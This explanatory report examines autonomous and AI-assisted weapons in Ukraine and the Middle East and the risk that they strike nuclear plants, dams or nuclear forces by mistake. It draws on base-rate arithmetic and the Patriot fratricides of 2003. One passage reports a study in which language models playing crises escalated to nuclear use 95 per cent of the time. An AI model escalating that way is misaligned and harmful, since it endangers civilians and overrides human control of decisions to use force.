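# AI-controlled weapons and the risk of strikes on nuclear plants, dams and nuclear arsenals

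## Autonomous weapons and the sites at risk

Once a person has activated it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Simple kinds have existed for decades, and the war in Ukraine has added cheap drones that carry a camera and a small computer. In the same war, Russian troops have occupied a nuclear power plant near the front, an explosion has destroyed a large dam, and Ukrainian drones have hit airfields that house nuclear-capable bombers. These events raise the possibility that an autonomous weapon, or a strike on a target largely selected by software, could hit a nuclear plant, a dam or a country's nuclear forces by mistake. There is no public evidence so far that an autonomous weapon has hit a nuclear plant. The concern is an inference from what the weapons do and how the sites work.

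### What counts as autonomous

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Many governments share this definition, which appears in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025. A person switches the weapon on, and it strikes when sensor readings such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signature fit a "target profile", the set of features that the weapon treats as marking a target. The user does not choose the particular object, and probably will not know in advance which object the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where.

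An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence. Landmines qualify, as do ship-mounted guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles. Apart from mines, the ICRC says, armies typically use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and with an operator watching who can intervene. The ICRC is concerned about the loosening of these limits, with weapons that search for targets and are used against more types of target in more kinds of place.

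Many weapons described in headlines as AI weapons fall outside the definition because their software only steers. *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (Militarnyi, 2026) announced the "world's first AI-controlled" mission by a ground robot in December, but the AI was a navigation system. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reported a Ukrainian adviser's warning that Russia's long-range Geran drones now navigate by stored pictures of the terrain. This makes the drones harder to throw off course but does not change who picks the target.

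Terminal guidance also falls outside the category of autonomous weapons. It steers a weapon automatically in the last part of its flight, often by machine vision, towards a target that a person has already chosen. AI-assisted targeting is outside the category too, because software proposes or ranks targets and a person approves them. The bomb then used may have no autonomy at all. Remotely piloted drones are the furthest from autonomy, since a pilot watches the drone's camera picture over a radio link or a thin optical fibre and steers until impact.

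### One drone from launch to impact

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test flight outside Kyiv of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a small Ukrainian strike drone with terminal guidance. The pilot flew the drone with a control stick and picked a target on his monitor, a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. When a red flash showed that the software had locked on, he let go of the stick. The onboard computer then compared the camera feed with what it had learned from hours of combat footage and steered the drone to the car. In combat, the software takes over for roughly the last 500 metres.

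The head of the test team told NPR that humans select the target. The company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, described the same kind of technology more loosely, as software that can navigate, choose a target or fly towards one by itself. Of these three functions, only choosing the target makes a weapon autonomous.

A Russian drone appears to have crossed that line on 6 July 2026 in the city of Zaporizhzhia, some 50 kilometres from the nuclear plant of the same name. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, which draws on a New York Times investigation, operators launched it with about five others towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. The drones transmitted nothing and had no antennas through which an operator could have reached them. Near the station, the drone's software chose a target, most likely propane tanks. Before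 reaching it, the drone hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded beside people who were sheltering, killing three.

| Step | Ordinary piloted drone | Lupynis with terminal guidance | Drone at Zaporizhzhia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the area | Person | Person | Person |
| Flying there | Person | Person | Software |
| Choosing the object to hit | Person | Person | Software |
| Final approach | Person | Software | Software |

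People disagree about what to call this strike. Ruberry (2026) used the strongest label in the title *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. The weapons specialist Amy McAuliffe, in *Lethal algorithms*, calls the same strike "partial autonomy" because operators picked the general area. The drone was an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, because a person chose the neighbourhood but software chose the target. But McAuliffe has a point, since the choice of neighbourhood limited the errors the software could make.

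The evidence is better than usual for such claims, though it comes from one side. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) attributes the account to Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the onboard computer had no encryption, so investigators could read the stored terrain images and the code listing the classes of object to attack. Without that data they would have had little evidence, because, as Hindustan Times points out, a drone that chooses its own target can carry the same airframe, camera and computer as one that only stays locked on a target it has been given. Investigators would face the same problem with drone wreckage found beside a reactor building.

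### Why jamming pushes armies towards autonomy

A radio-controlled drone needs a command signal from its pilot, a video link back and often satellite navigation. Jamming blocks these signals, while spoofing replaces a navigation signal with a false one. Both armies jam so heavily along the front that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach their targets.

A Ukrainian attack near the village of Borysivka shows why jamming can lead pilots to prefer drones that can finish an attack without contact. According to Digi24's *„Viespile” și „Bondarii” ucigași care au speriat Kremlinul*, which retells a New York Times report, jamming had twice stopped a pilot from hitting a Russian drone team with ordinary drones. A second pilot then flew a Bumblebee, made by a company run by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. He selected the target building and pressed a button, and the drone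 hit the building even though he lost contact with it on the approach.

Fibre-optic cables and mesh networks are other ways round jamming. Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%* that fibre-optic drones now make up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. But a cable limits how far and how freely a drone can fly. Russia has built mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay each other's signals. The advantage of onboard software is that there is no link to jam and no transmission to reveal the operator's position.

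Terminal guidance, however, covers only the last stretch of the flight. If the link fails before the pilot has picked a target, the drone is wasted unless it can find one on its own. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* described an operator guiding the drone to an area, where it then searches for a target itself. He warned that on a 200-kilometre flight, a system error could make the drone a threat to friendly troops or civilians.

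A shortage of people also pushes Ukraine toward autonomous weapons. Its army is smaller than Russia's, and software that makes decisions for the operator might let one person run many drones. These pressures don't force armies to remove people from the decision to attack. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* describes a Latvian interceptor drone, Blaze, that tracks its target automatically, waits for a person to confirm the attack, and destroys itself if the link breaks. Those limits are easier to accept for a drone that hunts other drones than for one that has to hit a tank through jamming.

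### What is in use in late 2026

Terminal guidance is the routine technology in Ukraine. The defence ministry said in September that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. The Fourth Law, which makes the Lupynis, says its add-on module costs from $150 and raises hit rates two to five times. A ministry at war and a company with a product to sell both have reasons to choose flattering figures, and McAuliffe notes that reliable numbers do not exist. Reports suggest that AI-guided drones are a small percentage of the total, but Azhnyuk said in *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield* (Kakissis, 2026) that Ukraine would build over 7 million small piloted drones this year, and one per cent of that would be over 70,000.

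Accounts differ on whether Ukraine also fields autonomous weapons. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, said, as relayed by UNIAN, that all systems now on the battlefield keep a human in the loop to a large extent. But Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently defence minister, told the New York Times that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea, and that quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. McAuliffe is wary of the second claim because the quadcopters were reportedly pre-programmed, which makes it unclear whether they selected any targets themselves. She adds that the Crimean system is not in mass production. Ukraine most likely has such weapons, has used them a few times, and does not yet rely on them.

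The targets in these accounts are often fixed, as plants and dams are. Fedorov spoke of fuel storage, the Zaporizhzhia drone was apparently looking for propane tanks, and the founder of the Ukrainian firm X-Drone told the New York Times about software that finds and hits static objects such as an oil tank. So drone software is already searching for industrial equipment as well as vehicles.

It also arrived faster than informed people expected. In October 2025 the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* judged full autonomy "well out of reach", partly because a small drone cannot carry enough computing power. Nine months later the Zaporizhzhia drone carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a board that retails from $249. The sceptics were thinking of a machine that could make sound choices on a battlefield. A classifier that recognises one class of object is far simpler, and it has proved enough for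 someone to launch a drone.

Tom's Hardware lists four families of Russian weapons in which Ukrainian investigators have found or reported the same board: the V2U, a drone that has flown in combat since February 2025; the mass-produced Molniya, the type that hit Zaporizhzhia; the MS001, an upgraded version of the long-range Shahed; and the S-71M cruise missile. The chip proves that a weapon can process images, but not that it picks targets. The evidence that a weapon picks targets is strongest for the V2U, because variants from late 2025 had no hardware for outside communication. It is thin for others, such as a new Russian drone called Koshchei. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, passed on a Ukrainian report that Koshchei has "AI capabilities", but the only specific function mentioned besides reconnaissance was obstacle avoidance. The long-range types deserve the closest watching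 because they can reach sites far behind the front.

In the Middle East, the news of 2026 concerns AI-assisted targeting. The American Maven Smart System, built by the company Palantir, sorts satellite, radar and video data, classifies objects and gives each detection a confidence score. Once a target has been formally identified, Maven recommends weapons and ranks courses of action, and an officer authorises the strike or passes it up. US Central Command counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the war with Iran by 9 April, 1,000 of them on the first day, according to Vision of Humanity, a site of the Institute for Economics and Peace. It is not publicly known which of those targets Maven proposed. Klare (2026), in *AI Goes to War*, finds it hard to imagine that Maven played no part in the strikes on Iranian leaders, which is a reasonable guess but unconfirmed. He also notes that most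 American unmanned weapons remain under remote control.

Israel's systems in Gaza reportedly follow the same pattern, with the Gospel proposing buildings as targets and Lavender proposing people. The Israeli military disputes this and describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

Human approval is a better safeguard against mistakes when the person has more time for each decision. The US Army's stated aim for Maven is 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, and in exercises 20 soldiers have used it to do work that took 2,000 people in 2003. If 20 people shared those 1,000 decisions, they would have a little over a minute for each. One Israeli officer told journalists that he gave each Lavender target 20 seconds. At that speed, AI-assisted targeting is still legally distinct from an autonomous weapon, but a mistaken entry is about as likely to get through with either.

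### The three kinds of site

A nuclear power plant makes heat by splitting uranium in a reactor, a steel vessel in which water circulates around fuel rods. In most designs, a thick shell of reinforced concrete and steel, called the containment, surrounds the reactor and holds in radioactive material if something goes wrong. Operators move used fuel to a deep pool of water, which in some designs is outside the containment. After some years, they often move it to dry casks of steel and concrete.

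A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor is shut down. This decay heat starts at 6 or 7 per cent of full power and falls to well under 1 per cent after a day, which in a large reactor is still many megawatts. Pumps must carry the heat away, and they need electricity, so a plant's safety depends on power lines and generators as well as thick walls. The electricity normally comes from the grid (off-site power), and diesel generators start if the grid fails. The loss of both is called a station blackout. This happened at Fukushima in 2011, when an earthquake cut the grid connection, a tsunami flooded the generators and three reactor cores melted.

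A dam is a simpler structure, a wall of concrete or a bank of earth and rock that holds back a reservoir. Gates and a spillway let surplus water past, and many dams have a power station at the foot. The hazard comes from the stored water and depends on the volume and height of the reservoir, who lives downstream and how much warning they get. Damage to the power station or a gate falls far short of a breach. Some reservoirs also supply nuclear plants with cooling water.

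A country's nuclear forces are spread across its territory and beyond, and include missiles in silos or on trucks, submarines, and bombers on airfields. The state detects attacks and controls these weapons through a nuclear command system of sensors, communications and headquarters. Klare writes that the American system exists so that the president learns of an incoming strike and can order a response. The United States is modernising this system at an estimated cost of $154 billion over ten years, which will bring AI into it too.

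Some of the equipment that supports nuclear arsenals is also used in conventional war. A bomber may carry nuclear or conventional weapons, and a radar may watch for both kinds of attack. Strategists call this overlap entanglement. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones it had smuggled close by in trucks, and claimed hits on 41 aircraft, some of them long-range bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. According to Ukraine, drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route, and their warheads armed automatically when they detected a target. Ukraine attacked the aircraft as part of a conventional war, but Russia also counts them as part of its nuclear deterrent, so the main danger of striking such a base is how the other government interprets the attack, more than the blast itself.

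### Accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation

Escalation is deliberate when a government chooses to widen or intensify a war. It is accidental when it starts with an event that nobody in authority intended, such as a malfunction that sends a missile across a border. It is inadvertent when somebody intends an act but fails to foresee its effect on the other side. For example, a commander orders a strike on an air-defence radar, and the enemy mistakes it for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces.

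Autonomous weapons fit these categories awkwardly, because a person decides to launch them but doesn't pick the specific target. If a commander sends out drones to hunt radars and one hits a power plant after mistaking its equipment for a radar, any escalation that follows is accidental. If the drone hits a real radar that belongs to the enemy's nuclear warning network, the weapon has done what its users asked, and the escalation is inadvertent. The country under attack may have no quick way to tell these cases apart, or to distinguish either from a deliberate strike. At Zaporizhzhia, investigators had a readable computer to work from, and their findings still took seven weeks to become public.

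## Three views of how much autonomy adds to the danger

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons believe that letting software pick targets makes both a catastrophic strike and a wider war more likely. Some lawyers and strategists answer that people attack dangerous sites, keep faulty target data and decide to escalate, so blaming the machine excuses the people responsible. The United States government and some roboticists see autonomy as a possible remedy, because a weapon that can identify what it is aimed at might avoid mistakes people make today.

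Most of this debate concerns soldiers, civilians and nuclear launch orders, and hardly anyone in it considers reactors or dams. Applying its arguments to those sites requires a further inference, which is sometimes weak.

### Mistakes that repeat

If the software in ten thousand drones mistakes water tanks for missile launchers, any drone that meets such a tank may attack it, whereas a pilot who confuses the two makes a single mistake. An article in Common Dreams (2021) makes a stark version of this argument, in which one targeting algorithm "deployed across an entire continent" makes the errors of individual humans look trivial. The article borrows the weapons expert Paul Scharre's image of a runaway gun, a faulty machine gun that keeps firing after the gunner releases the trigger. The gunner can still break the ammunition belt or point the gun somewhere safe. The article claims that autonomous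 weapons lack such a safeguard by definition, which goes too far, since navies typically have an operator watching their automatic guns. But the claim is true of a drone with no antenna, because it cannot receive an order to stop.

Shared mistakes are worse than scattered ones. Suppose 1,000 pilots and 1,000 identical autonomous drones each attack one object, and both groups are wrong 1 per cent of the time on average, so each should make about ten mistakes. The pilots' mistakes will mostly fall on different objects on different days, and after the first few a commander can warn everybody else. But the drones may make all ten in one afternoon, when the fleet first meets a type of building that was missing from its training pictures. Mistakes clustered like this are particularly bad for a nuclear plant, because its safety relies on backups that seldom fail at the same time.

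Stop Killer Robots, the coalition behind the treaty campaign, also warns in *Military and killer robots* that fast, unpredictable weapons could make conflicts "spiral rapidly out of control". It doubts that a power to cancel attacks would help much, because a commander could not absorb the data in time. In a joint appeal reported by UN News (2023), the UN and the Red Cross said autonomous weapons may make governments more willing to fight, because the weapons seem to reduce the risk to soldiers and civilians.

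A war could widen even if no weapon goes astray. Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation, talking about surveillance, said that autonomous systems "don't need to kill people to undermine stability" (quoted in World Economic Forum, 2018). A country that believes its rival's software can find all its missiles may fear losing them in a first strike and take risks to avoid that.

Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, says in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) that the risk of misidentifying a target is "incredibly high" because machines cannot read "contextual signals" as a human does. Her examples are soldiers who are wounded or want to surrender. Her argument applies only partly to power stations, because their locations are mapped and the reasons for sparing them don't involve injury or surrender. It still applies in one respect, because cameras detect shapes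 and heat, and the reason for sparing a building may not be visible to them.

Linda Pentz Gunter, who runs the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, fears that autonomy could make drones more dangerous to reactors. Her *Deadly drone dangers* reviews drone strikes at nuclear sites in Ukraine, Russia and the United Arab Emirates, then discusses Mykhailo Fedorov's enthusiasm for autonomous drones, which he has called "the new nuclear weapons". She calls them "a grim prospect given the propensity for loss of control" among the drones already in use.

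Her examples show that drones reach nuclear sites, but they are weaker evidence about autonomy because nobody has shown that any of those drones chose its own target. Operators also lose control of drones partly because of problems with radio links, and onboard software might reduce those losses. She wants drones out of the skies, nuclear plants shut down and nuclear weapons abolished, which goes much further than a rule about software.

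Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, see a much greater risk of global catastrophe from combining military AI with nuclear weapons than from swarms of autonomous weapons. They count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least a million people across several regions within a few years. They doubt that swarms will reach that level soon, because making enough of them would cost too much compared with the means of mass killing that states already have. For nuclear weapons, they describe six ways in which AI used in, around or against the weapons and their command systems could lead to escalation. Because their threshold is so high, their warning is more about nuclear arsenals than about any single plant or dam.

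Extending the campaigners' case to all these sites means assuming that software will misread them at least as often as people do, or in worse clusters, and that nobody will be able to stop it in time. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) gives some precedent for the misreading: American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003. But the Patriots had human operators in the loop, so these incidents also count against the view that a human check is enough.

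### People who choose the targets

The lawyer Rebecca Crootof wrote her defence of this view after a strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, for which some people suspected an AI model. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, argues that the important fault lay in "a deeply flawed decision-making process for target selection", whether or not the process included AI. The United States has not disclosed whether it did, according to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*

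Crootof points out that American forces made similar mistakes in Afghanistan, killing at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021. She blames the operators' habit of reading ambiguous information as proof of what they already believed. She cites a review of more than 2,000 incidents that found misidentification caused half of all civilian harm in Afghanistan. The review also found that special operations missions succeeded more often as they harmed fewer civilians, so taking care had not made the military less effective.

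Under President Biden the Pentagon hired about 166 people to reduce such harm, but Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth then eliminated their positions. If Crootof is right, that decision did more to endanger wrongly listed buildings than any software change. If a database listed a building at a nuclear plant as an ammunition store, a piloted aircraft and an autonomous drone would both go to the wrong target, and the more accurate weapon would be more likely to hit it.

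States also attack nuclear sites deliberately. Pentz Gunter notes that the United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear fuel installations in June 2025 and again in February 2026, but spared the reactor at Bushehr. Rafael Grossi, who heads the International Atomic Energy Agency, has said that the problem is war, not nuclear power, a remark Pentz Gunter finds incredible. Even Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), which argues for stricter rules, describes the "gravest danger" as governments deliberately using these weapons against civilians.

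In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, the strategist Peter W. Singer (2026) makes a similar argument about nuclear war. He was responding to the attention given to studies such as one from King's College London, in which language models playing out international crises turned to nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. He argues that no real leader would give a machine that choice, because politicians do not even let software choose a judge, and autocrats are even less willing to share power. American law calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

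Singer adds that armies have little use for AI in a nuclear strike, because the targets are large and mostly chosen in advance. They want it to find "a needle in a moving haystack", such as a hidden missile launcher.

He still thinks AI is "making it more likely that humans will start a nuclear war", and he describes three ways this could happen. Governments that expect the leader in AI to win everything will race each other, and feel less secure as they do. Deepfakes, faulty analysis and overconfidence will lead them to misjudge each other. New weapons will also leave leaders less time to think. He estimates that they have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming attack and respond, and that manoeuvring hypersonic missiles cut this to less than ten minutes. This third danger has as much to do with missiles as with AI, and his remedy is to regulate the missiles.

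One reader commented on the essay that leaders may still consult an AI adviser before a first strike, and that retaliation is easier to automate. The Soviet Union built a system for that purpose, called Perimeter or "Dead Hand", in the 1980s. Singer's argument therefore applies more strongly to the decision to start a nuclear war than to the decision to retaliate.

His argument also doesn't cover cases where a conventional weapon sets off the crisis. A drone can hit a nuclear bomber on an airfield without a president handing over the launch codes. The needle in his haystack could be a truck carrying a nuclear missile, if the country being searched has such trucks. AI would then be doing the conventional job he says armies want it for, and could still cause a nuclear crisis.

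The claim that people are the danger is most convincing if better data, more careful staff and calmer leaders would remove most of the risk, whatever the weapon. Campaigners reply that autonomy makes it harder to hold those people to account, since the programmer, the manufacturer and the commander can all blame each other. Crootof answers that the law already has this accountability gap. Nobody is criminally liable unless someone acted wilfully, and the state is responsible only if there was an internationally wrongful act. She wants a way to compensate victims of wartime accidents, partly to give armies a reason to prevent such accidents.

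### Weapons that hold their fire

*Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a US working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, sets out the case for autonomy. Its best-known example is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived seven years of American attacks and hundreds of bombs before a handful of laser-guided ones destroyed it. A more accurate force needs fewer bombs and can use smaller ones, so it damages less of the surrounding area.

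The officials also described automatic safeguards. Munitions can destroy or deactivate themselves when they miss. Software can search hours of surveillance video for hospitals and other protected objects, and help commanders mark further areas as off limits or requiring higher-level approval. One American gun mount already had programmable no-fire zones. Under Pentagon policy, autonomous weapons were to break off an attack or ask a human if they could not finish it in the time their commander intended. The paper doesn't mention nuclear plants or dams, but large, fixed sites ought to be among the easiest to put on a list of places to avoid.

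Many of the paper's examples, though, involve only guidance. People chose the bridge at Thanh Hoa as the target for the laser-guided bombs, so the example is little help in deciding whether software should select targets. Stop Killer Robots makes this objection, arguing that armies can have better precision without giving up human control.

Washington has nonetheless kept to its position. The United States (2019) added that the technology could make incidents easier to investigate, and its *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020) repeated the main list of benefits. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, citing Newsweek, a US paper for the UN conference of November 2026 argued that appropriate use of autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians compared with weapons that lack them.

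Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes a more radical argument. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, a paper that the US Army's research office helped to fund, he writes that "simply being human is the weakest point in the kill chain". He argues that frightened soldiers shoot first because they want to live, but a robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can wait when it can't identify what it detects, or let the enemy destroy it. Arkin (2015) asks readers to consider weapons "deciding when not to fire", such as a cruise missile with better awareness of its surroundings.

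Arkin (2017), in *A robotocist's perspective on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, describes how this might work. His "ethical governor" is a piece of software that checks a proposed attack before the weapon can carry it out. It applies two tests:

- The attack must break none of the prohibitions that programmers have taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement.
- A human commander must have given an obligation to attack.

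If either test fails, the weapon doesn't fire. An interview with Arkin in HuffPost's *How can we improve the act of killing?* mentions programming that would keep such weapons from striking certain areas. A nuclear plant would be an obvious area to include. His chapter also describes a US Naval Postgraduate School project in which underwater robots complete a search while staying out of forbidden regions.

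Arkin tested his prototype only in simulation, and in 2017 he thought battlefield use was "likely a decade or two away". He supported a moratorium in the meantime. Even afterwards, he would allow such weapons only on narrow missions, alongside soldiers and with a way for humans to override them. The drone at Zaporizhzhia had no hardware through which anyone could override it. Arkin did not propose weapons like the drones now flying over Ukraine, so his work is not a defence of them.

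Arkin and Crootof discuss the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Arkin blames "scenario fulfilment", the human habit of distorting new information to fit expectations. Crootof says the ship's combat system labelled the airliner as a fighter jet and the crew deferred to it despite contrary evidence. A robot might not have shared the crew's expectations. But if it had received the same wrong label, Arkin's governor could have checked every rule correctly and still allowed the shot.

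Defence officials today talk more about jamming and competition than about ethics. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that British officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. One of them said that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". This argument is about winning and has no bearing on whether the weapon is safer.

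One safety argument for autonomy is that it can help drones cope with jamming, though the American paper of 2018 doesn't make this argument. A drone that has lost its link or received a false position may come down anywhere, including on a power station, but one that can recognise the ground below it is more likely to stay on course. Dahm (2026), in *AI-controlled weapons are here and scary*, describes Hivemind, software from the American company Shield AI that should let Ukrainian drones change route and divide targets among themselves despite jamming.

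Recognition by camera can also fail. Crootof recounts a Pentagon research test in which eight Marines got past a system trained to recognise Marines, some by somersaulting and one by pretending to be a fir tree. So onboard vision may keep some drones from straying but cause others to attack objects that only look like targets. No published comparison shows which effect is larger.

Karolina Zawieska, writing in the same UN volume as Arkin, doubts that armies would build his kind of weapon. She argues that military research aims at tactical superiority, so designers may see little practical reason to restrain their weapons, and that the promise of humane robots could make war easier to accept. Because her objection is about motives, it would hold even if the governor worked perfectly.

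### Claims that can be true together

Crootof agrees with the campaigners on more than her paper's title suggests. She writes that "AI enables bad results at unprecedented speed and scale", which is close to the case of the runaway gun. If a clerk enters the wrong building in a database, software can make the error more dangerous by turning it into an attack before anyone looks at the entry again.

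She also shares Arkin's low opinion of human judgement under pressure. She wants better procedures and institutions, while he hopes to build a machine that does better than people, but an army could pursue both approaches.

The campaigners and the American government can both be right, because the campaigners are talking about a whole war and the government about a single strike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pilots hit the wrong object in 2 per cent of attacks and autonomous drones in 1 per cent. If cheap autonomous drones let the army make 4,000 attacks instead of 1,000, the number of wrong objects hit rises from 20 to 40, so people living near a power station face more danger even though each attack is safer.

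Even on a ban, supporters and opponents disagree less than their slogans suggest. The Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) reports that the UN-Red Cross appeal of August 2026 does not call for a blanket ban. According to Kampmark's *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots* (2026), the appeal would prohibit unpredictable weapons and those that target people. Kathleen McKendrick, a British Army major, opposes a ban in the World Economic Forum's *Banning autonomous weapons is not the answer*, but she too rejects weapons that behave unpredictably, and thinks existing law already forbids them. A drone that hunts for industrial equipment does not target people, so the proposed ban would cover it only if it counts as unpredictable.

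The main disagreement is over the final human check. Campaigners want a person to control each use of force, and Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran, promises that "humans will always make final decisions". Crootof says a human in the loop "is not a solution", because people tend to defer to the machine. Campaigners often cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 refused to believe a computer's warning of American missiles. A counterexample is the crew of the Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after mistaking it for a fighter. Two cases are too few to show how often people catch a machine's mistakes.

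### The facts that would settle it

Nobody has reliable figures for how often autonomous weapons hit the wrong target, or for how often piloted ones do in the same conditions. The review Crootof cites gives the share of harmful incidents that involved misidentification, not the number of mistakes per strike. CNA (2018), an American defence research organisation, urged the UN talks to focus on reducing unintended attacks rather than on human control for its own sake. That seems right, but governments would have to publish counts of mistaken strikes. They do not even agree that the weapons are in use. In November 2026, months after the Zaporizhzhia strike, IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* relayed a news agency's report that experts had seen no evidence of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use.

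How much danger a somewhat higher error rate adds depends on the damage the errors do. If most stray drones break equipment that a plant can repair or replace, the result is more fires and repair bills. But if a few hits in the wrong combination can release radioactive material or empty a reservoir, rare clusters of errors matter more than the average error rate, and the campaigners' argument is much stronger.

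After an AI-controlled attack on a nuclear base, much depends on how the attacked government interprets it. Singer expects misjudgement because rival militaries do not know what each other's AI can do, and the first clash between two such systems will probably come in a real crisis. The attacked government can step back if it accepts that the drone made a mistake, but if it doubts that explanation or has only minutes to consider it, it may respond as if the attack were deliberate.

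The case made by Arkin and the American officials also depends on the limits holding when a war is going badly. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) describes the key issue as ensuring that machines do what commanders intend. That offers no protection if the commander intends to hit the plant or has switched off the no-fire zone. Washington's recent diplomacy doesn't help its case. According to Politis' *Όπλα AI χωρίς «φρένο»*, which relays the Washington Post, the United States and Russia pushed to weaken a UN draft in September 2026, and the final text dropped its references to predictability and reliability. Even if a commander leaves every safeguard on, the weapon needs an accurate position, and an enemy may spoof its navigation to give it a false one.

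## How an autonomous weapon could strike the wrong site

A false position is only one way a weapon can end up at the wrong site. Software can misread an object, a database can hold an old description of a building, a drone can come down somewhere its operator never intended, and a person can approve a bad proposal after a glance. All of these have happened in war, but in most of the documented cases the weapon did not choose its own target. The cases are evidence about the sensors, maps and navigation that autonomous weapons also rely on, so any conclusion about autonomous weapons themselves is an inference.

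### Many harmless objects, few real targets

A false positive is an object that software wrongly classifies as a target. The damage from false positives depends on the quality of the software and on how many harmless objects it inspects for every real target.

In an invented example, a group of autonomous drones searches a district that contains 5 missile launchers and 1,000 other objects of about the same size, such as lorries, water tanks and sheds. The software recognises a real launcher 90 per cent of the time and mistakes a harmless object for one 0.1 per cent of the time. There are enough drones to attack everything it marks as a launcher.

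- Correct attacks: 5 × 0.9 = 4.5
- Wrong attacks: 1,000 × 0.001 = 1
- Share of attacks that are wrong: 1 ÷ (4.5 + 1), or about 18 per cent

Even though the software correctly identifies 99.9 per cent of harmless objects, nearly one attack in five would hit the wrong thing. If four of the five launchers drive away before the drones arrive, the expected number of correct attacks falls to 0.9 while the expected number of wrong ones stays at 1, so more than half the attacks would be mistakes even though the software is just as accurate as before. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, and it is worst where real targets are scarce, as they often are around a power station or a dam far behind the front.

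Published figures on military software don't include the false-positive rate needed for this calculation. Air Force Times reports that, in Pentagon data from 2024, the American targeting system Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. A Ukrainian drone developer told the same outlet that automatic targeting detects less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged.

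These figures combine two kinds of failure. Software can miss a camouflaged tank, which is a problem for the army using it, or it can identify a tank where there is none, which is more dangerous for people living near a power station. An overall accuracy of 60 per cent doesn't show how often the second kind happens. The data are also at least two years old, and the field changes quickly.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

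The best-documented case of the base-rate problem in combat involves the Patriot air-defence missile system during the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. Patriot's software sorts the objects its radar detects into classes such as aircraft or ballistic missile. Its job in the invasion was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. It was not assigned to shoot at aircraft, though it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

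On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was flying back to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The battery shot it down and killed both crew. On 2 April, according to The Register (2004), two Patriots brought down an American F/A-18 returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The software had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery that he believed was an enemy missile site.

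John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the two shootings at the request of the general in charge of air-defence training. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two were against friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent were wrong. (That this matches the invented example is a coincidence.)

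A very small error rate in the software was enough to produce that result. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, calculated that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. With some 60 Patriot units operating, there were possibly millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft.

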